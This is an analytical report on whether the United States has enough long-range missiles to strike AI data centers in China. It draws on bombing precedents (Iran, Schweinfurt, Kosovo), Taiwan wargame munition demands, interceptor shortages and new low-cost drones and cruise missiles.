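Iran's missile arsenal has recovered faster than its reported production of 50 missiles a month can explain. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) cites an Israeli estimate of just over 1,000 missiles left in early April. By November, a low-confidence American intelligence estimate was 1,500 to 2,500. Seven months of production would add only 350. Iran probably dug out missiles that bombing had buried, and the Israeli figure leaves out short-range missiles that the American one may include.

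### Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s, the heaviest non-nuclear bunker-busting bombs, on the enrichment plant at Fordow and two on the plant at Natanz. A submarine fired Tomahawks at Isfahan. Five months later, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, reported that Fordow, Natanz and the above-ground buildings at Isfahan were still in ruins. Iran had filled in craters at Fordow and scattered 19 cooling units around the Natanz grounds, probably so that another attack would not destroy them all. Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium in any significant amount.

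Satellite images published just before the second war showed the same contrast. Granados and Breeden (2026), in an analysis for *The New York Times*, found repairs at a dozen or more missile facilities but only limited work at the major nuclear sites. This was partly because Iran gave priority to missiles, which were one of its few means of deterring another attack. Another reason, which Albright and colleagues point out, is that rebuilding the nuclear plants would take many kinds of imported equipment that are under sanctions.

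Iran put more effort into sites that the attackers had not recently destroyed. Work continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the June 2025 strikes had not hit. An attack can also turn one target into two. After a drone attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran moved centrifuge manufacturing to Isfahan within about seven months but also repaired Karaj, so the attackers had to bomb both places in 2025.

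Israel destroyed Taleghan 2, an explosives-testing site near Tehran, in October 2024, Iran had nearly finished rebuilding it by November 2025, and Israel announced in March 2026 that it had struck the site again, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel apparently also hit Natanz and Isfahan again in the first week of the 2026 war, along with a covert weapons site called Minzadehei, according to FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

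After two campaigns, American strikes on Iran resumed in July 2026, and President Trump said that Pickaxe Mountain would be hit soon. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) casts doubt on whether even GBU-57s could destroy it, and adds that the United States has few of them and is still replacing those it used in 2025. It calls bombing Iran every few months "insufficient and unsustainable" as a way to keep the country from ever getting a nuclear weapon.

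### Schweinfurt and the German aircraft industry

In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from factories in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. Nearly every engine and vehicle needed bearings, so British and American planners saw the industry as a "bottleneck" target, in Correll's words. American bombers attacked on 17 August with high-explosive and incendiary bombs. By September the town's output had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the bombing's effects. The bombers returned on 14 October, and German fighters and guns shot down about 60 of the 291 aircraft sent.

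The Americans could not keep losing a fifth of their bombers on a single raid. They stopped flying deep into Germany without fighter escorts and did not return to Schweinfurt until 24 February 1944, a gap of 19 weeks. In that time Germany put one official in charge of bearings, with first claim on men and materials, moved production to other towns and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. It also had large stocks to draw on. The Survey found that machine tools were damaged much less than the buildings around them, so workers could often dig them out and use them again. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its level before the raids.

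WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories* counts 22 attacks on the town during the war, which dropped a total of 7,933 tons of bombs. Production stopped completely only when American infantry captured Schweinfurt in April 1945.

The aircraft industry followed a similar course. During Big Week, the last week of February 1944, the Allies bombed factories that made most of Germany's aircraft and, according to the Survey, damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the buildings. Yet Germany built about 40,000 aircraft in 1944, up from about 25,000 in 1943, partly because it had split 27 large airframe complexes into 729 smaller plants, some of them in mines and tunnels. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* treats this dispersal as one of the most important effects of the bombing.

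People who studied the same records have disagreed about what the raids achieved. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the Survey's work on overall effects, called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*, because fighter production rose after them. The historian Richard Overy compares output with what Germany had planned to build. His *Why the Allies Won* cites German officials' calculation that in 1944 they made 31 percent fewer aircraft and 35 percent fewer tanks than planned. Both can be right, because production can grow and still fall well short of the plan. Overy's comparison is more useful to an attacker who wants to slow a growing industry, and the delay estimates for AI compute work the same way.

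The other dispute is about whether the pause between raids mattered. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the Allies had missed their chance by not bombing the bearing plants again at once. The Survey found that the raids on the plants had no measurable effect on essential war production. But it could examine only the interrupted campaign that took place, so its finding doesn't refute Speer. Adam Tooze makes a related criticism of the British in *The Wages of Destruction*. He argues that raids on the Ruhr, Germany's coal and steel region, halted the growth of arms production in 1943, and that Bomber Command wasted this success by shifting its attacks to Berlin.

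Big Week also forced German fighters to come up and defend the plants, and American escorts shot down many experienced pilots, who were harder to replace than their aircraft. An attacker would not gain a similar benefit from striking data centers.

### Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, from 24 March to 10 June 1999, to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. US Air Force B-52 bombers launched CALCMs, nuclear cruise missiles converted to carry conventional warheads, from far outside Serbian air defenses. The Air Force had fired 90 CALCMs at Iraq in four days the previous December, so its stock was already low, at roughly 150, when the war began. Within about two weeks, it had fewer than 100.

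No factory was making new conventional air-launched cruise missiles. The Air Force asked for money to convert another 92 nuclear missiles, but this would take many months, and the Kosovo war ended first. The campaign continued with other weapons. The Navy fired more than 200 Tomahawks, and aircraft over Serbia did most of the bombing with guided and unguided bombs. The shortage did little harm, mainly because Serbia's air defenses survived but could not stop NATO aircraft from flying overhead at medium altitude.

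NATO had to repeat some attacks. In early May it blacked out about 70 percent of Serbia with weapons that shorted out power lines. Engineers restored most of the supply within about a day, so NATO did it again, and later in the month it used explosive bombs that caused more lasting damage. Its list of targets also grew from 169 on the eve of the war to more than 900 by the end, though little of that increase was due to dispersal. NATO had expected Yugoslavia to give in after a few days and kept adding targets when it didn't.

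### Why the attacks paused

| Target | Attack | Next attack | Gap | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweinfurt | 17 August 1943 | 14 October 1943 | 8 weeks | Heavy bomber losses |
| Schweinfurt | 14 October 1943 | 24 February 1944 | 19 weeks | No long-range escort fighters |
| Iranian missile plants | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 | 8 months | Ceasefire |
| Taleghan 2 | October 2024 | March 2026 | 17 months | Not attacked in the June war |

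The Eighth Air Force could not sustain further losses of bombers and crews, and in Iran the pause was political. None of these gaps came from a lack of bombs. An attacker that depended on stand-off missiles would face the same political pressures and could also run out of weapons. Even a full stock would not guarantee a quick second round, because a president who had stopped the fighting would have to decide to restart it.

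### Finding out what is left

Before attacking again, planners have to know what survived and what the other side has rebuilt, and they have often been wrong about both. After the war in Kosovo, NATO said it had hit 93 Serbian tanks. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed. Serbian troops had used decoys and may have towed some wrecks away.

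It can be hard to tell what is happening inside buildings, even though they are easier to find than tanks. Before the second war, Iran put roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, which hid any work from satellites. UN inspectors saw vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels but told member states that they could not confirm the activity's purpose without access, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*.

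The American government gave two accounts of whether Iran was rebuilding. In written testimony in March 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capacity. At the hearing, Gabbard said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026) reported both versions. The difference mattered because Trump had justified the new war by calling Iran an imminent threat.

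Estimates of the missile force varied just as much. In May, *The New York Times* reported an intelligence assessment that Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles. The American commander in the region called such reports inaccurate but gave no figure. FDD, which favors further strikes, objected that the 70 percent figure combined cruise and ballistic missiles. Underground bases explain some of the disagreement. Attackers had often collapsed only the entrances and left the missiles inside intact, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. An analyst could reasonably count those missiles as out of action in April and as part of the arsenal in July, once Iran had cleared the tunnels.

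Damage estimates can also go out of date. Real Clear Defense's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Ballistic Missile Production Capacity?* (2026) notes that analysts had to revise theirs for the October 2024 and June 2025 strikes because Iran kept rebuilding. It suggests that Iran may have built underground copies of some of its factories, though there is no significant public evidence for this. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* cites leaked company documents alleging that every Iranian drone plant has two replacement sites ready. If so, an attacker that destroyed a plant would then have to watch two other sites, and might not know where they were.

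Dispersal on the German scale could more than triple the number of missiles needed. Hitting 27 large complexes with 29 missiles each, the middle estimate for an AI site, would take about 780. Hitting 729 small plants with only four missiles each would take more than 2,900, about four fifths of the long-range missiles the United States probably had left after the Iran war.

### Where AI sites differ

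AI chips are more like Iran's centrifuges than its rocket fuel. Iran could make fuel without its best mixers, but it could not enrich uranium without centrifuges, and it did not quickly replace the ones it lost. Few factories make advanced chips, so a country that lost most of its chips and could not import more might recover as slowly as Iran's nuclear program did. China, though, could use its weaker domestic chips, much as Iran used older methods to make fuel.

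Bombing would probably also do more harm to the equipment in an AI facility than it did to German machine tools, which were heavy and could survive a collapsed roof. Racks of chips are delicate, and fire, smoke or water from firefighting could ruin many that the explosion missed.

It would also be harder to rely on a stockpile. Germany's stored bearings and Iran's stored parts kept production going during repairs. Stored chips could do the same, but they would sit idle until needed and lose value as better ones came out. A government short of chips would have a strong reason to install them all.

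The biggest difference may be that the attackers in all three wars could eventually fly over their targets and hit them again with ordinary bombs. Attackers striking the Chinese interior might need long-range missiles for repeat strikes as well as the first.

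## What else would the same missiles be needed for, above all over Taiwan?

In the best-known public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, American forces fired about 5,000 long-range missiles in three to four weeks. The United States probably had only about 3,600 long-range land-attack missiles left after the Iran war. Firing 1,000 JASSMs at AI sites would use up five to seven days' supply for Taiwan's defense at the wargame's pace. A strike on mainland China could also start the war those missiles are meant for. The United States might then run short within days of the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles.

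### The wargame behind the shortage argument

Many public claims that the United States would run out of missiles in a war over Taiwan go back to CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a report on a wargame. Mark Cancian, who later worked on CSIS's inventory estimates, designed the game with Matthew Cancian of the Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of MIT. The game starts with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Players moved ships, aircraft and missiles around a map of the western Pacific in turns of three and a half days. Dice and computer programs decided the results, under rules based on past wars and published weapons data.

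The team ran the game 24 times and changed the assumptions between runs, such as whether Japan joined the fighting or whether Washington allowed strikes on the Chinese mainland. China failed to take the island in most runs but succeeded when Taiwan fought alone. The United States usually lost two aircraft carriers, more than a dozen other surface ships, and from 90 to 774 aircraft.

Most of the roughly 5,000 missiles were JASSMs and LRASMs, according to the full text reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2023). The designers assumed that the United States would have about 450 LRASMs and 3,650 JASSM-ERs. In every scenario, the American side used up all its LRASMs within the first few days, while JASSMs did not run low until the third or fourth week. Seth Jones, a defense analyst at CSIS, repeated the 5,000 figure in a separate report covered by Defense Daily, and other studies have relied on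 it since.

The team's numbers don't all agree. Cancian, Cancian and colleagues' slides for the House committee on China, *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, show LRASMs lasting three to seven days and JASSM-ERs about 30. But they list only 500 JASSM-ERs as used, which is inconsistent with a total of 5,000. The figure may be missing a zero, or it may count only missiles assigned to the Pacific. The team's report explains its figures in far more detail, so it is the better guide.

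### Why LRASM matters most

To conquer Taiwan, China must move an army across roughly 100 miles of sea. In the wargame, China had 96 amphibious ships and large civilian ferries, enough to land about 8,000 troops on the first day. Its troops always got ashore, and the outcome then depended on whether they could capture a port or airfield, and keep it working, before the defenders sank their supply ships.

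Few American weapons could sink those ships quickly. Chinese missiles kept surface warships away for weeks. Submarines did great damage but had to keep returning to port for more torpedoes. Taiwan's own anti-ship missiles ran out in the first or second week. Bombers did better because they could fly from bases that most Chinese missiles could not reach, and a squadron of 12 carried about 200 missiles.

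The bombers needed so many missiles because warships can shoot most of them down. Under the game's standard assumptions, only 5.6 percent of subsonic cruise missiles hit their targets. At that rate, 450 LRASMs would score about 25 hits against a fleet of 96 transports and their escorts. The real number might be higher, since LRASM is hard to detect and ships eventually run out of interceptors. In one variant of the game, 25 percent of anti-ship missiles get through, which would mean more than 110 hits from the same 450 missiles.

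JASSM-ER could take over part of this job if it can hit moving ships, but public information on that is unclear. The standard version of the game assumed it had some ability to do so, which made the American side's task much easier. When the designers removed that ability, JASSM-ERs could still strike ports and airfields, but once the LRASMs ran out, aircraft had to attack the fleet with shorter-range weapons, and more aircraft were shot down or had to turn back.

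Tomahawks played a small part because the ships carrying them were mostly out of range until the fourth week. Using a Tomahawk on an AI site would therefore hurt Taiwan's defenders less than using a JASSM-ER, at least in the first month.

Because the two missiles share a production line, replacing JASSMs fired at AI sites would leave less capacity to build LRASMs. In 2023 the Pentagon planned to buy 581 JASSMs and 88 LRASMs. The wargame report called this balance "backward" and favored shifting production toward LRASM, which shares about 70 percent of its design with JASSM. If the line's maximum of 860 missiles a year covers both types, replacing 1,000 JASSMs would fill it for 14 months, during which Lockheed would make no LRASMs. The Air Force could keep LRASM production going, but would then wait longer to replace the JASSMs.

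### Newer estimates

In CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, written after the Iran war and based on several wargames, Jones estimates that the United States could use hundreds of LRASMs and thousands of JASSM-ERs in the first week of a war over Taiwan. That is faster than in the 2023 game, where 5,000 missiles of all kinds lasted three weeks or more. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the roughly 1,500 JASSM-ERs left after the Iran war would run out within the week.

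Jones stresses that, well before it attacked Iran, the United States lacked enough munitions for a long war with China. He also thinks a debate about missile numbers leaves out other weaknesses, such as poorly protected air bases and worn-out ships.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reached a bleaker conclusion a month before the Iran war. Its *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026) uses a computer simulation, Tidalwave, to track fuel, munitions and losses over a year. In the simulation, LRASMs and the Navy's main interceptors run out within five to ten days of sustained fighting. How long JASSM-ERs last depends heavily on whether commanders can use other weapons instead.

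| Source | LRASM stock | LRASMs used or needed | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS wargame, 2023 | about 450 (assumed for 2026) | all of them | the first few days |
| Slides for the House committee | 440 | 440 | 3 to 7 days |
| Heritage Foundation, January 2026 | under 250 or under 450 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 5 to 10 days of sustained fighting |

Heritage puts the stock of LRASMs at fewer than 250 "operational" missiles in one place and fewer than 450 in the whole inventory in another. The lower figure may exclude missiles that are not ready for use. Heritage's estimate of the number needed, which comes from a congressional wargame, is two to five times the stock. If the Pentagon bought 115 a year, the number it planned to buy in fiscal 2025, closing the gap would take five to eight years.

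These sources agree partly because they overlap. The slides describe the 2023 game, and Heritage cites CSIS for its claim that key missiles would last less than a week. Tidalwave adds its own assumptions that the heaviest fighting starts on day 30 and that new supplies arrive at a fixed daily rate, which Chinese attacks then reduce.

### What 1,000 JASSMs would cost Taiwan

The wargame's missile use gives a rough measure of what a strike on AI sites would take from a war over Taiwan. If American forces fired 5,000 missiles and about 450 were LRASMs, at most 4,550 were JASSMs. Trench Art's *The U.S. Air Force Has Too Few Missiles* (2026), by the defense writer David Axe, puts the bombers' combined use of JASSM-ERs and LRASMs at 3,600, or about 3,150 JASSM-ERs once the LRASMs are subtracted. Over three weeks, that is between 150 and 217 JASSMs a day.

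A thousand JASSMs would therefore last five to seven days, or supply about five full attacks by a squadron of 12 bombers. The loss would matter more now than it would have before the Iran war:

| JASSM-ERs available | Days at the wargame's pace |
|---|---|
| 3,650 (the wargame's assumption) | 17 to 24 |
| 1,500 (probably left after the Iran war) | 7 to 10 |
| 500 (after spending 1,000 on AI sites) | 2 to 3 |

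New deliveries might add a day or two. The United States also has perhaps 1,800 of the original JASSMs, but according to the slides, players used none of them in the game because they preferred longer-range missiles.

Missile use would be less steady than these averages suggest, and commanders with fewer missiles would fire them more carefully. The effect on Taiwan also depends on whether JASSM-ER can hit ships. If it can, the United States would have given up two thirds of its largest reserve of anti-ship missiles. If it can't, the defenders would still have every LRASM but would struggle to keep captured ports and airfields closed. China could then bring in troops on merchant ships and cargo planes, which is how its players hoped to win.

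The wargame gives a president a reason not to attack AI sites during a war over Taiwan. Its report calls strikes on infrastructure in mainland China "counterproductive distractions", except for those on ports and airfields, because they took a long time to affect the fighting and used forces needed immediately to defend Taiwan. Destroying an AI site would likewise do little to stop a landing already under way.

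### If the strike itself starts the war

China might respond to strikes on AI sites in its territory by going to war, so the United States might not be able to treat Taiwan as a separate, later decision, as the calculation so far assumes. The wargame report warns of "grave risks of escalation" from strikes on the mainland and advises the Pentagon not to plan on them, even though China has already invaded Taiwan in its scenario. An unprovoked attack on data centers would give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate.

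China might still keep its response small to avoid a wider war. If it didn't, the United States would need its missiles in a different order than in the wargame. Under the game's rules, China needs 30 days to mobilize for an invasion, so LRASMs might not be needed for a month, but Chinese missiles could hit American bases within hours. If China then invaded, the United States would have fewer JASSMs and possibly fewer aircraft to carry them.

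A strike on AI sites might also weaken the American position in Japan. According to the wargame report, bases there are indispensable to defending Taiwan, because fighters cannot fly enough missions from Guam. The report also found that many Japanese officials think the United States needs Tokyo's permission to fly combat missions from Japan, except to defend Japan. A government that had not agreed to the strike, and faced Chinese retaliation for it, might refuse to let the United States use the bases. Losing access to them could hurt Taiwan more than the loss of 1,000 missiles.

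### Interceptors would run short first

American bases in the Pacific rely on four main interceptors. Patriot protects a base or city against missiles in the last part of their flight. THAAD stops ballistic missiles higher up and covers a wider area. Navy warships fire the SM-3 and SM-6. All four have been used against Iran.

In August 2026, a second Heritage study, *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein, 2026), compared the remaining stocks with what a war against China would require. The Maritime Executive reports the figures in *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. The CSIS estimates in the last column come from *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (Army Times, July 2026).

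| Interceptor | Left (Heritage) | Minimum needed (Heritage) | Left (CSIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | 1,500 | 7,000 | under 1,000 |
| THAAD | 200 | 1,400 | 234 to 278 |
| SM-6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | no July figure |
| SM-3 | 400 | 1,100 | no July figure |

By Heritage's count, the United States has 3,100 interceptors, a fifth of the 15,500 it needs. The 15,500 is a minimum for the study's most optimistic scenario, in which American strikes prevent half of China's ballistic missiles from being launched. Defense One (2026) quotes the same study as saying that the stock is less than a tenth of what a long, intense war would take.

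Heritage also assumes that defenders fire three interceptors at each incoming missile. At that rate, 3,100 interceptors could engage about 1,030 missiles, and China has about 2,700 ballistic missiles alone. The CSIS wargame assumed two shots at each missile aimed at a ship, each with a 70 percent chance of success, which would stop 91 percent of the missiles. Firing two would stretch the American stock to about 1,550 targets but let a larger share of them through. Both totals are optimistic because the interceptors are spread around the world and many cannot stop every type of missile.

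The estimates are uncertain, particularly for THAAD. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), a news summary of work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, repeats an older CSIS estimate that the Iran campaign used 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors, which would have left 70 to 170. The July figure is much higher, and THAAD's production rate of 96 a year is too low to explain the difference, so CSIS probably revised its estimate of how many were used. Heritage may also understate the need because its study leaves out China's cheap drones, as Defense One points out.

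The shortage matters for follow-up strikes as well as for defense. Fein warns that Chinese missiles could put Andersen Air Force Base on Guam out of action in the opening days of a war. In the CSIS wargame, 90 percent of American and Japanese aircraft losses happened on the ground. An air force with plenty of JASSMs could still be unable to launch a second wave if its bases were under attack.

Fein argues that strikes on the mainland are vital because a Chinese missile destroyed before launch needs no interceptors. But the United States needs enough interceptors to survive until those strikes take effect. Under Heritage's assumptions, each ballistic missile destroyed on the ground would save three interceptors. A JASSM that hits a data center saves none, and would probably leave one fewer for attacking launchers. Heritage's advice conflicts with the wargame report's, which is to avoid relying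 on mainland strikes, but both would give military targets priority over data centers.

### Iran, Ukraine and allied orders

The most immediate competing demand is a renewed war with Iran, which President Trump was considering in November. That month, according to J News Network, CSIS concluded that the United States had enough missiles to fight Iran again, though a war with China would cause "great concern". A second campaign that used as many long-range missiles as the first would leave about 1,100 Tomahawks and 400 JASSM-ERs. Those 1,500 missiles would barely cover the middle estimate of what an initial strike on China's AI sites would require. A second campaign would probably need fewer missiles, however, because the first destroyed much of Iran's air defense.

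A shortage of interceptors may already have limited what the United States does in the Middle East. According to reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, it persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. If the reports are right, he held back for lack of defensive missiles even though he had thousands of cruise missiles. Chinese retaliation would be a much greater threat than Iranian retaliation.

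Ukraine competes for interceptors but not for the strike missiles considered here. It relies on Patriots to stop Russian ballistic missiles, and 17 other foreign countries use them too. CSIS estimates that Lockheed makes about 650 of the latest version a year and sends half of them abroad. At that rate, the United States would need more than three years to replace the Patriots it used against Iran in the spring, even by CSIS's lowest estimate of that number.

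Allies have also ordered large numbers of strike missiles. Japan has modified a destroyer to fire Tomahawks and is waiting for 400 of them, but the Pentagon may delay delivery to refill its own stock. Australia has bought more than 200 and the Netherlands 175. The three orders total about as many Tomahawks as the US Navy requested for fiscal 2027, and at least four years of production at the recent rate. Poland has ordered 821 JASSMs and the Netherlands 120.

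Taiwan's own orders matter even more for its defense. Taiwan is waiting for about $32 billion of American weapons, including ground-launched Harpoon anti-ship missiles. In the wargame, 400 Harpoons that Taiwan had ordered did a lot to weaken the initial invasion. They would have to arrive before the fighting started, since no supplies could get through afterwards. Early delivery would make Taiwan less dependent on American LRASMs and JASSMs in the first week.

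### The case that stocks are sufficient

The administration denies a shortage but gives no figures. The Daily Signal's *Is the US Running Out of Missiles?* quotes Trump as saying the United States has "far more than we need". But Jones cites a press report that some administration officials privately doubt whether the United States could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan in the near term.

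The 2023 wargame is a better reason for confidence. The American side usually stopped the invasion even though it ran out of LRASMs within days. A squadron of four submarines in the Taiwan Strait sank eight amphibious ships every three and a half days, though it lost about a fifth of its strength over each such period. But the game was played with more than twice as many JASSM-ERs as the United States probably has now, so its results are less reassuring than they were in 2023.

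The number of missiles fired in a wargame is also a poor measure of the minimum needed to win. The CSIS players were told to pursue their best strategy, and the side with thousands of JASSM-ERs had little reason to save them. In Heritage's simulation, missile shortages seem to ease after the first weeks because China has destroyed so many of the ships and aircraft that would have fired them. Heritage calls this the "launcher paradox". If losses were that heavy, a larger stock might not help much. This applies less to bombers based in Alaska, Hawaii or Australia, which China would have trouble reaching.

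CSIS suggests that American combat experience might deter China until the stocks recover. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did badly, while American forces have recently shown great skill against Iran, the Houthis and Venezuela. Jones, however, finds it hard to believe that "empty bins" will deter anyone. Chinese leaders would also have to consider the risk of nuclear war and of losing most of their navy, as China did in nearly all of the CSIS games. Those risks would remain if the United States had fired 1,000 JASSMs at AI sites, but they might matter less to a government that had just been attacked.

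## Could cheaper or shorter-range weapons fill the gap?

Cheaper weapons could start to ease the missile shortage around 2028, but they probably won't end it for strikes deep inside China. Guided bombs are plentiful and powerful, but an aircraft has to fly close to its target to drop them. New low-cost drones and cruise missiles fly much farther, but those with published figures carry at most a tenth of a JASSM's payload, and most are not yet in service.

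### How bombs sustained the war in Iran

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran but fired only about 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSMs, so it must have hit about 10,900 targets with other weapons, mainly cheaper short-range ones. Using one JASSM on each of those targets would have cost about $28 billion and required three times as many long-range missiles as the country probably has now.

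Most of a guided bomb's price is its JDAM kit, which costs $66,000 and guides the bomb to within 5 to 30 meters of its target, according to CSIS. A bomb with the kit costs less than 4% as much as a JASSM with the same payload. The Small Diameter Bomb has wings and glides farther than a JDAM, though still well under 100 miles. It costs $67,000, or $265,000 for a version that can follow a moving target.

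American aircraft could fly close enough to drop these bombs because many of Iran's air defenses were gone, and a rapid decline in Iran's attacks made it easier to operate from bases in the region. By CSIS's count, Iran launched at least 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war, but after a week its missile launches had fallen by 90 percent and its drone launches by 83 percent.

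CSIS doubts that the United States could fight China mainly with short-range weapons, because of China's air defenses and its large stock of long-range missiles. Aircraft dropping these weapons would need nearby bases, which China could keep attacking with its missiles. A strike limited to AI sites would also leave most of China's air defenses working, so the attacker might never be able to switch to bombs.

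The Army's truck-launched Precision Strike Missile has a range of more than 300 miles and doesn't depend on air superiority. But the Army had few of them before the war and has only about 30 to 40 percent of those left, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4*.

### The LUCAS drone

LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. CSIS gives it a range of about 500 miles and a 40-pound warhead. CSIS put the price at $35,000 in April 2026 and $55,000 in August. All these figures are approximate because the manufacturer, SpektreWorks, has published no detailed specifications (Parsch 2025, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*).

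American forces first used LUCAS drones in combat against Iran, but they had too few to match Iran's salvos. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon planned to mass-produce them. On 4 November the Pentagon announced that it had supplied more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command during the year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The Pentagon did not say which models. If all of them were LUCAS, their warheads together would weigh 52,000 pounds, as much as the payloads of 52 JASSMs.

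The Pentagon wants many more drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported in October that Hegseth was seeking the $50 billion through the pending reconciliation bill. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, describes a $9 million contract for the robotics company Machina to prove that its machines can build LUCAS drones at remote locations. If they can, the military could make drones close to a war instead of shipping them there.

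China could probably shoot down a large share of these drones. Sandboxx's *America’s LUCAS kamikaze drones will get a lot scarier* calls them "easy pickings" for modern air defense systems, including one that China operates. It adds that these systems' interceptors cost around $1.3 million each, or 24 to 37 times as much as a drone. That ratio favors the attacker only if the defender has nothing cheaper to fire. American and Gulf forces shot down many Iranian drones with guns on helicopters and aircraft, and China could do the same.

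### The low-cost cruise missiles

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5 for the Low-Cost Containerized Missiles (LCCM) program. Soldiers would launch most of these missiles from the ground, out of ordinary-looking shipping containers. TWZ's *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan Laid Out* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy more than 10,000 over three years, starting in 2027, at prices fixed in advance. The Pentagon did not publish those prices, according to Reuters' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles* (2026).

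Anduril promised at least 1,000 missiles a year for three years, with the first due in early 2027, and Leidos promised an initial 3,000. That leaves about 4,000 of the 10,000 planned for the other two companies. The Pentagon will buy the missiles only if tests go well, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon signs deals with industry to rapidly field 10,000 low-cost missiles* (2026).

The program has made progress since May, but it is still at the testing stage. On 19 August the Pentagon launched one of the missiles at a New Mexico test range. Quwa's *US Affordable Strike Programs Moved From Slideware to Contracts in August* (2026) cites an account that identifies it as Anduril's Barracuda-500M, with a 100-pound payload and a range of more than 575 miles. In October Zone 5 showed a ground-launched version of its Rusty Dagger missile while expanding production (Newdick and Trevithick, 2026,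 *Ground-Launched Rusty Dagger Low-Cost Cruise Missile Seen For The First Time*). In early November Leidos was still organizing its suppliers (Singsit, 2026, *Leidos prepares US supply chain for cruise missile production*).

The Air Force has a larger program for missiles launched from aircraft, the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM). TWZ's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* describes agreements signed in July with three of the same companies. Fighters would carry some of the missiles, and cargo planes would drop pallets loaded with others. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force asked for $355 million to buy the first 1,000, or $355,000 each. About 85 percent of that money is in the reconciliation bill.

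A sale to Ukraine suggests that companies can build such missiles at roughly this price. In August 2025 the State Department approved the sale of up to 3,350 missiles for $825 million (Barton and Rosenberg 2025, *Rusty Dagger, RAACM cruise missiles behind USD825 million ERAM FMS to Ukraine*). That is about $246,000 each, including guidance modules and other extras. Zone 5 has begun deliveries, but in July it was unclear whether Ukraine was using the missiles in combat.

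| Weapon | Range | Warhead or payload | Price | Planned quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS | about 500 miles | 40 pounds | $35,000 to $55,000 | no public total | in service |
| Barracuda-500M (LCCM) | more than 575 miles | 100 pounds | not published | at least 3,000 | first batch due early 2027 |
| Leidos missile (LCCM) | not published | not published | not published | 3,000 | production due to start in 2027 |
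| FAMM, all types | varies | not published | about $355,000 | nearly 28,000 in five years | first deliveries due 2027 |

These missiles carry lighter warheads to save money, but they do not necessarily have shorter ranges. The Barracuda's reported range is about the same as the published figure for JASSM-ER. When the Air Force first asked companies for designs in 2024, it wanted a "500-pound-class weapon" with a range of at least 287 miles and only limited blast and penetration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Tests ‘Rusty Dagger’ Extended-Range Missile*. If 500 pounds refers to the whole missile, as weight classes usually do for bombs, the warhead is much lighter.

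### What a pound of payload costs

Dividing price by payload gives a crude measure of value. The weights below include the warhead's metal casing as well as its explosive.

| Weapon | Price | Payload | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | under $100,000 | 1,000 pounds | under $100 |
| LUCAS, lower price | $35,000 | 40 pounds | $875 |
| LUCAS, higher price | $55,000 | 40 pounds | about $1,375 |
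| JASSM | $2.6 million | 1,000 pounds | $2,600 |
| Low-cost cruise missile | $355,000 | 100 pounds | $3,550 |

Per pound of payload, the low-cost cruise missile costs more than a JASSM. The last row is uncertain because it combines the average FAMM price with the payload reported for the Barracuda. At the Ukrainian price of $246,000, the same payload would cost about $2,460 a pound, slightly less than on a JASSM. The low-cost missiles are attractive mainly because companies expect to build thousands a year and an attacker can send them to more places for the same money.

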